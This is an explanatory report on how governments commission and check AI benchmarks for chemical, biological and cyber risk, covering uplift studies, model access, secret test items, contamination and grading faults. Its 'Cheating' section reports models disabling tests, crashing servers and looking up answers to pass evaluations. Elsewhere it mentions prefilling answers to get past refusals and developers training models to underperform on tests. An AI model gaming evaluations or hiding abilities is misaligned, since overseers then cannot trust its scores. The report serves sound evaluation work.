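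This method gives more information than a percentage of correct answers, but the tasks soon become too easy. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Even at the slower rate, a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would grow to about 13 hours by December 2026. The longest tasks in the combined sets take people 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Anyone who builds a successor will need longer tasks and people willing to spend several days on each.

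The times also depend on who does the task. Participants see a self-contained task for the first time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### The Scale and SecureBio novice study

Baselines measure people and models separately, whereas an uplift study measures what people can do with a model's help. Zhang and colleagues describe one that Scale and SecureBio ran. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use AI models and tasks where they had only ordinary internet sources. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on coding tasks, typically one each, either with models or without. The tasks came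 from eight benchmark suites and included 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. The longest took up to 13 hours.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate this result by calling it 4.16 times more accurate. Participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, according to Scale AI, and those with models often gained a larger advantage as they spent longer on a task.

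On the virology questions, novices scored 5 percent without models and 28 percent with them, which is higher than the experts' 22 percent. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts at most 30, so some of the novices' lead may reflect the extra time.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, novices with models 25 percent and experts 33 percent. In DualChem, chemistry graduates with a model also scored slightly lower than the average model did alone. A benchmark score may therefore overstate what an inexperienced person would get out of a model, though the score may become a more accurate guide as people learn when to trust the answers.

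One long virology task showed no benefit from models, with participants averaging 58 percent without them and 53 percent with them. Both groups had received the research paper that contained most of what they needed, so a model had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions, which makes it hard to tell from this result whether models help.

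About 90 percent of the participants with models did not indicate that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This is worrying, but some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so a typical novice might have had more trouble.

All of these tasks took place on computers. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site had novices attempt work in a real laboratory, and models helped them less than results on paper might suggest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. A model from 2026 gave correct advice on points where a model from mid-2025 had failed, so repeating the laboratory study now might produce a different result.

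An uplift study needs a specialist in experimental design and enough staff to supervise participants for weeks. The most common problem is that the study takes so long that people are using better models by the time the results appear.

### Piloting and documentation

Before delivery, the builder runs the benchmark on real models to find faults in the questions and the software. In the pilot of the bacterial benchmark, the model sometimes mistook *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria, for Brussels sprouts, and it refused about 8 percent of the prompts. Ackerman and colleagues removed both kinds of response before grading, because neither shows how much a model knows about bacteria. Three of the experts tried the team's new grading tool, which sometimes skipped questions, and all three eventually switched to the tool the others were using.

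A pilot needs software engineers who are willing to read the logs. The most common mistake is recording a technical fault or a refusal as a lack of ability. To avoid this, *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses a program to classify each run as a refusal, a software error or a genuine attempt before passing it on for grading.

Pilots also reveal saturation. On two of ABC-Bench's three tasks, at least one model got a perfect score in every run, so those tasks can no longer separate the best models. DualChem can still measure improvement, since the best model got about a third of the questions wrong. Some of those questions may be faulty, which a buyer would have to check.

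In Scale's trial of DualChem, models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Sehwag told FedScoop that researchers would expect them to. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. *onepot-Bench 0* supports the finding on refusals with a separate set of questions. Refusals in its tests depended partly on how a question represented a molecule and how much reasoning the model did, neither of which changes how dangerous the molecule is.

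Still, a model that flags a question and then answers it has not necessarily made a mistake. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, and a good chemistry teacher would respond to many of them by warning the student and then explaining the procedure. A testing body would need experts to decide which questions a model should refuse before it could count these answers as failures. The lack of any connection between risk and refusal is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of flagged questions that models answered.

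The builder's last job is to document the benchmark so that others can run it and get the same score. This calls for a careful technical writer who was present while the team made its decisions. Small rules can change the score a great deal. Zhang and colleagues counted a model's refusal as zero on their long virology task, whereas Liu and colleagues adjusted their scores for refusals. Suppose a model refuses four out of ten questions and answers three of the other six correctly. It scores 30 percent if refusals count as wrong and 50 percent if the tester leaves them out. SecureBio's staff worked on both studies, so a buyer can't assume that one contractor always uses the same rule. Often only the people who wrote the scoring program know the rule, and they may have left by the time anyone asks.

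### Staff and costs

In its March 2025 notice about software engineering tests, NIST asked for contractors that had already assessed the capabilities or risks of the most advanced models. They also needed technical staff with three to five years of experience in AI. Merely using AI or assessing it for purchase did not count. The three-year minimum excluded anyone who had entered the field after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

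These criteria suit software engineering and AI research, where the people who understand the models also understand the subject. They would not be enough for a chemistry benchmark, because a company could meet them without employing a chemist. A company could also meet them without having collected a human baseline, because they required experience with only one of the listed tasks.

The European consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a broader mix of specialisms. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists each member's specialism. The last column of the table suggests where each one would be most useful in building a benchmark.

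| Organisation | Specialism | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Governance and risk modelling | Estimating the steps in a scenario and setting thresholds |
| GovAI | Threat modelling | Describing the actors and what they can already do |
| SecureBio | Biological threats | Writing questions and rubrics, and collecting baselines |
| Nemesys Insights | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Questions outside biology and the practical side of an attack |
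| Equistamp | Evaluation engineering | Building the software and running pilots |
| FAR.AI | Safety research and red-teaming | Testing safeguards and leading the project |

Two of the six organisations would do most of their work before anyone writes a question, which suggests that the AI Office cares a lot about the link between a score and a threshold. The consortium's coverage is strongest in biology. It appears to rely mainly on one subcontractor, Nemesys, for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, though other members may have specialists whom the announcement doesn't mention.

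Human baselines can take a large share of the budget. If three experts attempt each of a benchmark's 100 tasks, at three hours per attempt and $100 an hour, the baseline takes 900 hours and costs $90,000, before the contractor has paid anyone to write or review a task. That is more than a quarter of the value of SecureBio's first order from NIST. A baseline for 600 half-hour questions, with three attempts at each, would cost the same. At this hourly rate, the human attempts at HCAST's tasks would cost more than $150,000.

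A contractor can save money by using fewer people or paying them less. Using one person per task cuts the cost to $30,000, but each task's baseline then depends on a single participant, who may be tired or poorly qualified. Paying three people per task the $41 an hour that ABC-Bench's participants earned would cost about $37,000. Specialists may not work for that rate, and a baseline from less capable people makes the models look better than they are. The expense also recurs whenever models saturate a benchmark, because new tasks need new baselines.

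## Access to models, hazardous knowledge and secret test items

A contractor can pilot a benchmark on models that anyone can use, but a testing body often wants results for a model that its developer has not yet released, or for a version without safeguards. This requires sensitive material from several owners. The developer controls the model and wants to protect its trade secrets. Governments and a few specialists hold the knowledge needed to write the most dangerous questions, and they do not want it to reach attackers. The contract determines who controls the finished test items, which lose much of their value once a developer has trained a model on them.

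### Levels of access to a model

| Access | What a tester can measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get from the model, with its safeguards on | Refusals can hide ability, and the developer may record the questions |
| Early version | Risks before release | The released version may behave differently |
| Version with fewer refusals | The model's underlying ability | It does not show how well the safeguards work |
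| Reasoning records | Why the model failed, or whether it cheated | The written reasoning may omit what really led to the answer |
| Weights | The effect of further training, and the model's internal workings | The tester needs its own computers and strong security |

The public version is often not enough, mainly because it refuses some questions. In the earlier example, where a model refused four of ten questions and got three right, a tester with only the public version would know that the model's true score lay between three and seven, but not where. A version with fewer refusals gives a single figure. Testers need both versions to judge the safeguards, because the difference between the two scores shows how much help the safeguards withhold.

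Testers most need access to a model's weights when the public has them too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests, so a test that leaves the safeguards in place understates what an attacker could get from the model. With a closed model, a tester can usually use a version whose safeguards the developer has removed, provided the tester trusts the developer to have done this without damaging the model's abilities.

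The AI Office is now considering access that goes beyond the model. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see training data, incident records and logs of how the company uses its own models. This would let them study risks that no benchmark can measure, such as whether staff respond when a monitoring system raises an alarm. These are still only ideas, to be discussed at the workshop in January 2027.

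### Whether American and British contractors share the access

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements allow testing before and after release and support work in classified environments. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

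NIST said in its announcement that evaluators from across the government may take part, but did not mention contractors. A developer that has agreed to let federal staff test an unreleased model has not obviously agreed to let Deloitte or SecureBio test it, and it can object because the arrangement is voluntary. CAISSI, as the office is now called, makes separate voluntary agreements with private evaluators, and could use them to bind a contractor to the confidentiality terms a developer wants. The developer would probably still want a say in who sees its model.

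UK AISI also depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models, but it can buy tests from people who never see those models. In November 2024 the institute, now the AI Security Institute, offered a bounty for evaluations of autonomous systems, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Applicants submitted a design, and those whose designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing, as well as feedback from the institute's staff while they built the test. The institute expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. A builder could develop the task on a public model, and the institute could later run it on an unreleased one.

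This protects the developer but makes the builder's job harder. A stronger model may find a loophole that no public model found, and the builder cannot see it happen. The testing body's staff then have to repair the task themselves, unless they can describe the fault to the builder without revealing anything about the model.

### Article 92 and the Commission's experts

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. The Commission's *Article 92* lists two grounds on which its AI Office may do so under the AI Act. The office may check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the documents the office has requested are insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

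A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the detailed rules in July 2026. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could reasonably object if the Commission demanded weights just to ask a model 600 written questions.

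The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported the broad access powers in the draft rules but recommended seven changes to the text as a whole.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This protects the investigation and also prevents the developer from reading secret test items in its logs and training its next model on them.

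Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. Under the regulation it can choose them in three ways:

- through an open call, from which it may also compile a standing list;
- directly from the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, as the European Commission explains in its rules for the panel;
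- through a procurement procedure under the EU's Financial Regulation.

The procurement route appears to allow the Commission to appoint a contractor as its expert. The Commission must first consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, what contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. None of these automatically rules an expert out. The expert must declare its interests, protect business secrets and maintain suitable security. The developer may object, but the objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

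The winners of the AI Office's 2025 tender do not automatically get this access. The Commission issued the tender a year before the regulation, and the regulation has no separate rule for contractors who help the office without an appointment. The consortium led by FAR.AI could write tests, run workshops and maintain software without being appointed. If the office wanted the consortium to attack the safeguards of an unreleased model, it would probably have to appoint the organisations involved and check each one's ties to developers. That could take weeks, so the office should ideally do it before an urgent case arises.

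### The 2026 notice on hosting open-weight models

To test an open-weight model, a testing body mainly needs computers to run it on, rather than the developer's permission. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (24 February 2026), NIST asked which companies could run such models for CAISI. The host would have to offer a newly released model within the first few business days, expand capacity quickly without advance booking, and keep no record of the questions and answers. It would also need a checklist to confirm that it was running each model correctly. Mistakes in setting up a model's reasoning or tool use can lower its score, and a tester could then report that a dangerous model is harmless.

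NIST revised the notice on 10 March, the day responses to the original were due, and gave companies six more days to reply. Most of the additions concern deeper access and security.

One addition was "raw" prompting. Chat services normally place a user's text inside a template that marks whose turn it is. Without the template, a tester can write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, which sometimes gets past a refusal. NIST also asked for direct access to the GPUs, the chips that run the model, so that CAISI could run any program on them. Its staff could then retrain a model to remove its safeguards or examine its internal workings, which an ordinary hosting service doesn't allow because it only returns answers.

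The revised notice also required the host to follow NIST's security standard for controlled unclassified information, which is government material that needs protection but is not classified. All equipment, storage and processing had to be in the United States. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and CAISI could avoid sending its questions to a Chinese company by running the models on American computers. But the hosting company would still handle the test items, so the benchmark's secrecy depends as much on the ban on keeping records as on the builder's own precautions.

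This was only a sources-sought notice, but NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026.

### Clearances and hazardous knowledge

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The person also needs a reason to see the specific material. In the United States, a company that handles classified information generally needs its own clearance, and it can apply only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. Large contractors such as Battelle and Deloitte already do classified work. A small nonprofit may be unable to start the process until it has won a contract, and may then wait months before its staff can begin work.

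The need for clearance varies by subject. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. An uncleared contractor therefore cannot safely write detailed questions about it. Classified vulnerabilities raise a similar problem for the cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires. Much of the relevant knowledge in chemistry and biology is in published journals, so an uncleared specialist can write useful questions in those fields.

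Unclassified material can still be dangerous once someone has organized it. To choose good questions, a builder needs a list of the stages at which attackers fail, but an attacker could use the same list to decide where to concentrate. Answer keys and rubrics are usually more dangerous than the questions because they contain the solutions. Logs need similar care because when testers remove a model's safeguards and it answers correctly, the log contains the instructions that the safeguards are meant to block. A contractor can reduce the risk by storing questions and answers separately, giving each reviewer only part of the set, and running the test on computers with no internet connection.

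DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) describes the British institute's proposed agreement with several suppliers, worth up to £19.5 million over three years, for research in areas from chemistry and biology to persuasion and criminal misuse. Suppliers would hold material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which falls within the lowest of Britain's three security classifications but needs extra care. They would need a security plan and certification under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme covering basic defences against online attacks. The notice does not mention security clearances for staff. A small research organisation could meet these requirements, but they would hardly be enough to protect detailed plans for a biological attack.

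DSIT told bidders that UK AISI's biological evaluations were restricted to peaceful applications, which also limits the hazard. A contractor might test whether a model can fix a failing experiment that uses a harmless microbe. More scientists can then work on the test, and a leak does less damage. The drawback is in construct validity, since someone who knows about real threats still has to judge whether success with the harmless microbe predicts success with a dangerous one. A testing body can split the work so that uncleared scientists write the items and a few cleared officials make that judgement.

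The institute also buys some of its security expertise. In June 2026, DSIT awarded Avella Security a short-term contract to continue providing specialist security and programme support for the institute's work (DSIT, 2026).

### Leaked items and inflated scores

A model can learn the answers to a test if the items get into its training data, a problem known as contamination. This can happen when someone posts the questions online, or when a developer keeps the questions that testers send to its model. A developer may also get items directly from the builder, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had paid for.

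The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of unseen items correctly and a share *m* of leaked ones, and that a share *c* of the benchmark has leaked. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, the expected score is

*p* + *c*(*m* − *p*)

If a model gets 50 percent of unleaked items and 95 percent of leaked items right, it will score 63.5 percent when 30 percent of the items have leaked. On a benchmark of 600 items, the standard error at 50 percent is about two points, so the leak would look like a large and statistically significant gain. Adding more items makes the score more precise but does not remove the error caused by the leak.

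The effects of contamination depend on what the test measures. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is and may cause a false alarm. On a test of safeguards, it can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer slightly different ones. A developer that knew the items could also train a model to fail a test of dangerous knowledge, which would hide a real risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation.

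Scale AI had the same concern about DualChem. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they get better at those tests without a matching gain in ability. He said it was essential that models had never seen the questions. The basic point is sound, although Fenkell did not say how large the effect was, and Scale sells evaluations, so it benefits if governments think they need new ones.

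Keeping test items secret is harder than writing new ones. Testing a closed model through its public interface sends the questions to the developer's computers, and they remain secret only if the developer does not keep them or does not use them for training. Testers can have the developer promise this in a contract, but they can seldom check that the promise is kept. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own computers or on those of a host that keeps no records.

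The European Commission does not explain in its tender why the new tools must be private, but contamination is a likely reason. A developer facing a fine has a stronger motive to prepare for a test than one that volunteered for it. Private tools also let the AI Office choose when to reveal what it is investigating. The public tests that the contractors adapt remain useful because outsiders can repeat them. If a model does much better on public items than on private ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the public items.

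### Who owns a test

Held-out items stay secret only if everyone with a copy has to protect them, so the contract's terms on ownership and publication are part of the test's security.

The clearest published terms are in the standard service contract of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Union owns everything the contractor creates for it once the buyer approves the work, and it alone decides whether to publish the results. It can also share the know-how with other contractors who agree to keep it confidential, so it could give a benchmark to a new supplier to fix or expand. The AI Office's tender has its own contract, which may differ, but EU institutions generally use similar conditions.

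The contractor keeps ownership of material that existed before the contract, and the Union receives a permanent, free and non-exclusive licence to use it. SecureBio could therefore keep using its Virology Capabilities Test with other customers. If the tender follows the standard terms, however, the Union will own the new tests SecureBio writes for the Commission, and the company could not sell them to CAISSI without permission.

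The standard terms also carry a risk for the contractor. They let the Union publish results that include older material, and the buyer may accept restrictions only on parts that are separable, replaceable and not substantial. A contractor that delivers an existing secret benchmark as its main product should therefore negotiate a special condition. Otherwise the buyer could publish test items that the contractor's other customers still rely on.

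In the United States, the ownership terms of NIST's orders for evaluations do not appear to be public. The standard federal clause on data normally gives the government unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under a contract, but it lets the contractor use and publish that data unless the contract forbids it. This suits most research but is dangerous for held-out test items, because a contractor could post them online or sell them to a developer without breaking the agreement. NIST would need to add a restriction to prevent this. Under a CRADA, the two sides negotiate the rights, and the law lets the laboratory withhold commercially valuable results from public-records requests for up to five years.

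The British government's standard terms for services, unlike its terms for grants, usually make the buyer the owner of newly created material. DSIT puts the detailed terms for evaluations in documents that bidders see. In its 2024 bounty, the institute was willing to buy or license "agent scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. A licence may be enough for such software, because its value does not depend on secrecy. But a testing body that accepts only a non-exclusive licence for test items should at least ban their sale to developers.

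### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy protects a test from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from criticizing bad items. Outside chemists, for example, cannot point out a wrong answer in a benchmark they have never seen. Mingyan Liu argued that developers have the same difficulty with the American order's classified benchmark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the government will share results with developers only "as appropriate", and that a company has few ways to challenge a decision that its model is covered.

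In the European Union, keeping test items secret may conflict with a developer's right to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation, a company that faces a fine can ask for the documents behind the European Commission's preliminary findings. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see unredacted documents from the file but may not share them with the company. The Commission can refuse access to its internal documents and, in exceptional cases, to other documents if disclosure would do too much harm. The regulation does not specify how these rules apply to test items. A developer could argue strongly that it cannot answer a finding based on a score without seeing the questions, so the first case that relies on a private benchmark may expose part of it. The AI Office would be wise to have replacement items ready before it brings such a case.

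Testing bodies can open a secret test to some outside criticism by publishing a random sample of its items. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the sample, and testers can later compare a model's scores on the published and secret parts to check for contamination. The comparison needs a fairly large sample. If a tester publishes 60 of 600 items and a model scores about 50 percent, the difference between the two parts has a margin of error of about 13 points. Publishing 200 items reduces the margin to about 8.5 points but reveals a third of the test.

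Samples also have to be safe to publish. If a testing body leaves out every hazardous item, the sample is no longer random, and readers learn little from it about the quality of the items that matter most. To have those items checked, the body can ask independent specialists to review the full set under a confidentiality agreement. The specialists should be free to publish their overall judgement and the share of items they found faulty, even if they cannot describe the items. Otherwise the public has to trust the testing body's account of the review.

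A testing body can publish items once it has stopped using them, provided they are not dangerous. Outsiders can then find faults in the old version, and the builder can avoid repeating them in the new one. To prove that the published items are the ones it used, the testing body can publish a cryptographic hash at the start. This is a short string computed from the full set, and it would be different if the set were later changed. But the delay is a serious drawback, because officials may have acted on a faulty score years earlier.

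Computing methods like those CAISI agreed to study with OpenMined may eventually make it easier to protect both the developer's and the tester's secrets. In one possible arrangement, each loads encrypted material into a protected part of a computer, which runs the test and releases only the score. This would stop the developer from reading the test items and the tester from copying the model. It would also make the logs harder to examine, and testers need them to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken question.

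Evaluators who spend years reviewing secret benchmarks may have nothing to show their next client. In its November call, the AI Office asks how to count such confidential work when judging an evaluator's expertise and track record. It also asks what embedded evaluators should be allowed to publish about their access, methods and findings, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state that the missing material affects its conclusions.

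## How a buyer can check the quality of a delivered benchmark

Few people outside the contractor and the testing body see a secret benchmark, so the buyer may be the only one who can catch its mistakes before officials rely on a score. Steunebrink (2026) writes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits frequently found unreliable graders, exploitable software and missing statistical tests even in widely used public benchmarks for AI agents. NIST lists among its open research questions how evaluators can judge an existing benchmark's quality from public information.

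### Wrong answers and ambiguous questions

Many wrong answers can survive review, as *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised this set of 2,500 expert-level questions. FutureHouse, which had earlier sold biology tests to the British institute, audited the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own literature-search agent and independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on how one read the question.

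Phan and colleagues later revised their paper and reported that experts disagreed with 18 percent of the answers in a similar subset, or 25 percent under another way of counting.

The way the organisers chose questions helps explain this. They kept a question only if leading models failed it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. A model that answers correctly will "fail" any question with a wrong answer key, so the filter lets almost all faulty questions through. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models can answer 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so 21 percent of the finished set is faulty. Any contractor that discards the questions current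 models can answer runs the same risk, and buyers encourage this practice when they ask for hard tests.

Wrong keys make capable models look weaker than they are. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong and a correct answer never matches a wrong key, a model with true accuracy *a* earns

*a*(1 − *e*)

from its correct answers. A model that is truly 90 percent accurate therefore earns 81 percent when a tenth of the keys are wrong, plus at most one more point if its own mistakes happen to match the wrong keys. With 30 percent of the keys wrong, it would earn 63 percent. The best models lose the most: at an error rate of 10 percent, a model with 40 percent accuracy loses only four points. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the error hides the most ability in exactly the models that should worry the buyer most.

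Ambiguity is harder to spot than a wrong answer. Suppose the vinegar question said the student rinsed her "glassware" with water, where it now says "burette". Water in the burette dilutes the sodium hydroxide and raises the result, but water in the flask of vinegar has no effect, because the amount of acid stays the same. A good chemist could therefore defend the answer "unchanged". The person who wrote the question was thinking of the burette and may never notice the ambiguity.

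### Graders that reward the wrong result

A sound question can still produce a wrong score if the grader is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for tests of agents, covering whether a task requires the skill being tested, whether the grader recognises success, and whether the report is complete. Applying the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks revealed faults that could misstate performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms. For example, a model that solves 20 percent of the tasks might appear to solve 40 percent.

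In KernelBench, models write code for graphics chips. The grader tested too few unusual inputs, so it passed faulty programs and overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percent. In OSWorld, models operate a desktop computer. Its grader looked for particular elements on real web pages, and after the websites changed, it understated performance in the Chrome browser section by 28 percent. A buyer who inspected that grader at delivery could have missed the problem because the websites had not yet changed.

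Grading errors can distort some conclusions more than others. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University examined whether agents can tell when they are likely to fail. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, some agents had looked overconfident because the answer key marked their correct answers wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, the agents' predictions about their own performance improved in almost every case.

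Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their automated grader for biology needed more rigorous study before anyone could call it effective. One difficulty was writing rubrics that account for the order of steps. A rubric that only checks whether each step is present will pass a laboratory procedure with the steps in the wrong order.

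### Cheating

Agents can also get a high score without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, regardless of the model's intentions. Some models found the solution somewhere they should not have looked, and others exploited a weakness in the scoring.

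| Benchmark | What models did | Minimum share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that their code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws), internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

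These are shares of all logs, including failed attempts. If models had solved 20 percent of the CVE-Bench tasks, cheating would account for almost a quarter of their successes.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* to the work reports that when Scale AI blocked models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A benchmark that no model cheated on during the contractor's pilot may therefore be vulnerable to next year's models.

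NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, and in cyber tests allows models to install software packages and visit approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench rules confined models to the files they received, although a human security researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new rules allow models to download it, forbid looking up published attacks, and state that crashing the server counts as a failure. Overly strict rules also make a score less accurate, because they stop models from using legitimate methods.

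CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. It learned this from their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting.

### Sampling error

A benchmark without any of these faults still gives an uncertain score. The best model on DualChem scored about 67 percent on 600 questions, so the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95 percent interval extends about 3.8 points on either side.

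NIST set out a more exact treatment in a 2026 report, AI 800-3. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar items that they represent. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 400 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of the other 200, for an average of 67 percent. The 95 percent margins are:

| Runs of the whole benchmark | On these 600 questions | On questions of this kind |
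|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.7 points | ±3.8 points |
| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.6 points |

Repeated runs of the same questions soon stop helping a buyer who wants to know about dangerous chemistry in general, and the money would be better spent on more questions. NIST tried its method, a form of regression that also estimates each question's difficulty, on 22 models and three public benchmarks. The margins of error don't account for wrong answers in the answer key, which lower the score by the same proportion however many questions there are.

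### Questions that have become too easy

Two benchmarks of 600 questions can differ greatly in how much they reveal about a new model. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, to relate a model's ability θ to an item's difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. When its ability is 4.6 units higher, the chance is 99 percent. The information a question provides about ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second, so a tester needs about 25 of the easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question. Truong and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every question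 and then give each model the questions most informative about its ability. This also helps a testing body because a developer sees fewer of the secret questions.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied these methods to biology. It found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still distinguished between the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk.

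An average can hide such gains. Suppose every leading model passes 480 of a benchmark's 600 tasks, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 120 from 20 to 50 percent. The overall score rises only from 84 to 90 percent. An official who sees a six-point rise may think little has changed, although the model improved by 30 points on the tasks that matter most. Buyers should ask for results by difficulty as well as an average.

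Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. It drew no confident conclusion from this about the actual risk, because benchmarks leave out so much of what happens in a laboratory.

### Whether the score tracks the risk

Construct validity is the hardest property to check. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. It warns that low validity can lead to poorly supported science and misguided policy, and provides a checklist for builders.

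A buyer has to decide early whether the test should measure capability or behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of whether a model does the right thing with a request, as opposed to tests of a specific capability. A refusal is often a good result on a safety test, but on a capability test it only hides what the model can do. If the contract does not specify which kind of test the buyer wants, the contractor can deliver a competent benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

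*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two statistical checks on validity, long used by psychologists, to 56 AI benchmarks. Scores on a test should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability, and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. A buyer could run 30 models on a new test of dangerous chemistry, an established chemistry test and a mathematics test. If scores on the new test correlated at 0.6 with the chemistry scores and 0.95 with the mathematics scores, the new test would probably be measuring general ability rather than ability in dangerous chemistry.

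Basing the benchmark on uplift studies, as NIST once proposed, would be more convincing. But each model needs its own group of participants, and with only five models, the correlation between benchmark scores and participants' results would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. So testing bodies will usually have to rely on specialists' judgement that the tasks resemble the steps at which real attackers fail.

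### Acceptance tests for a contract

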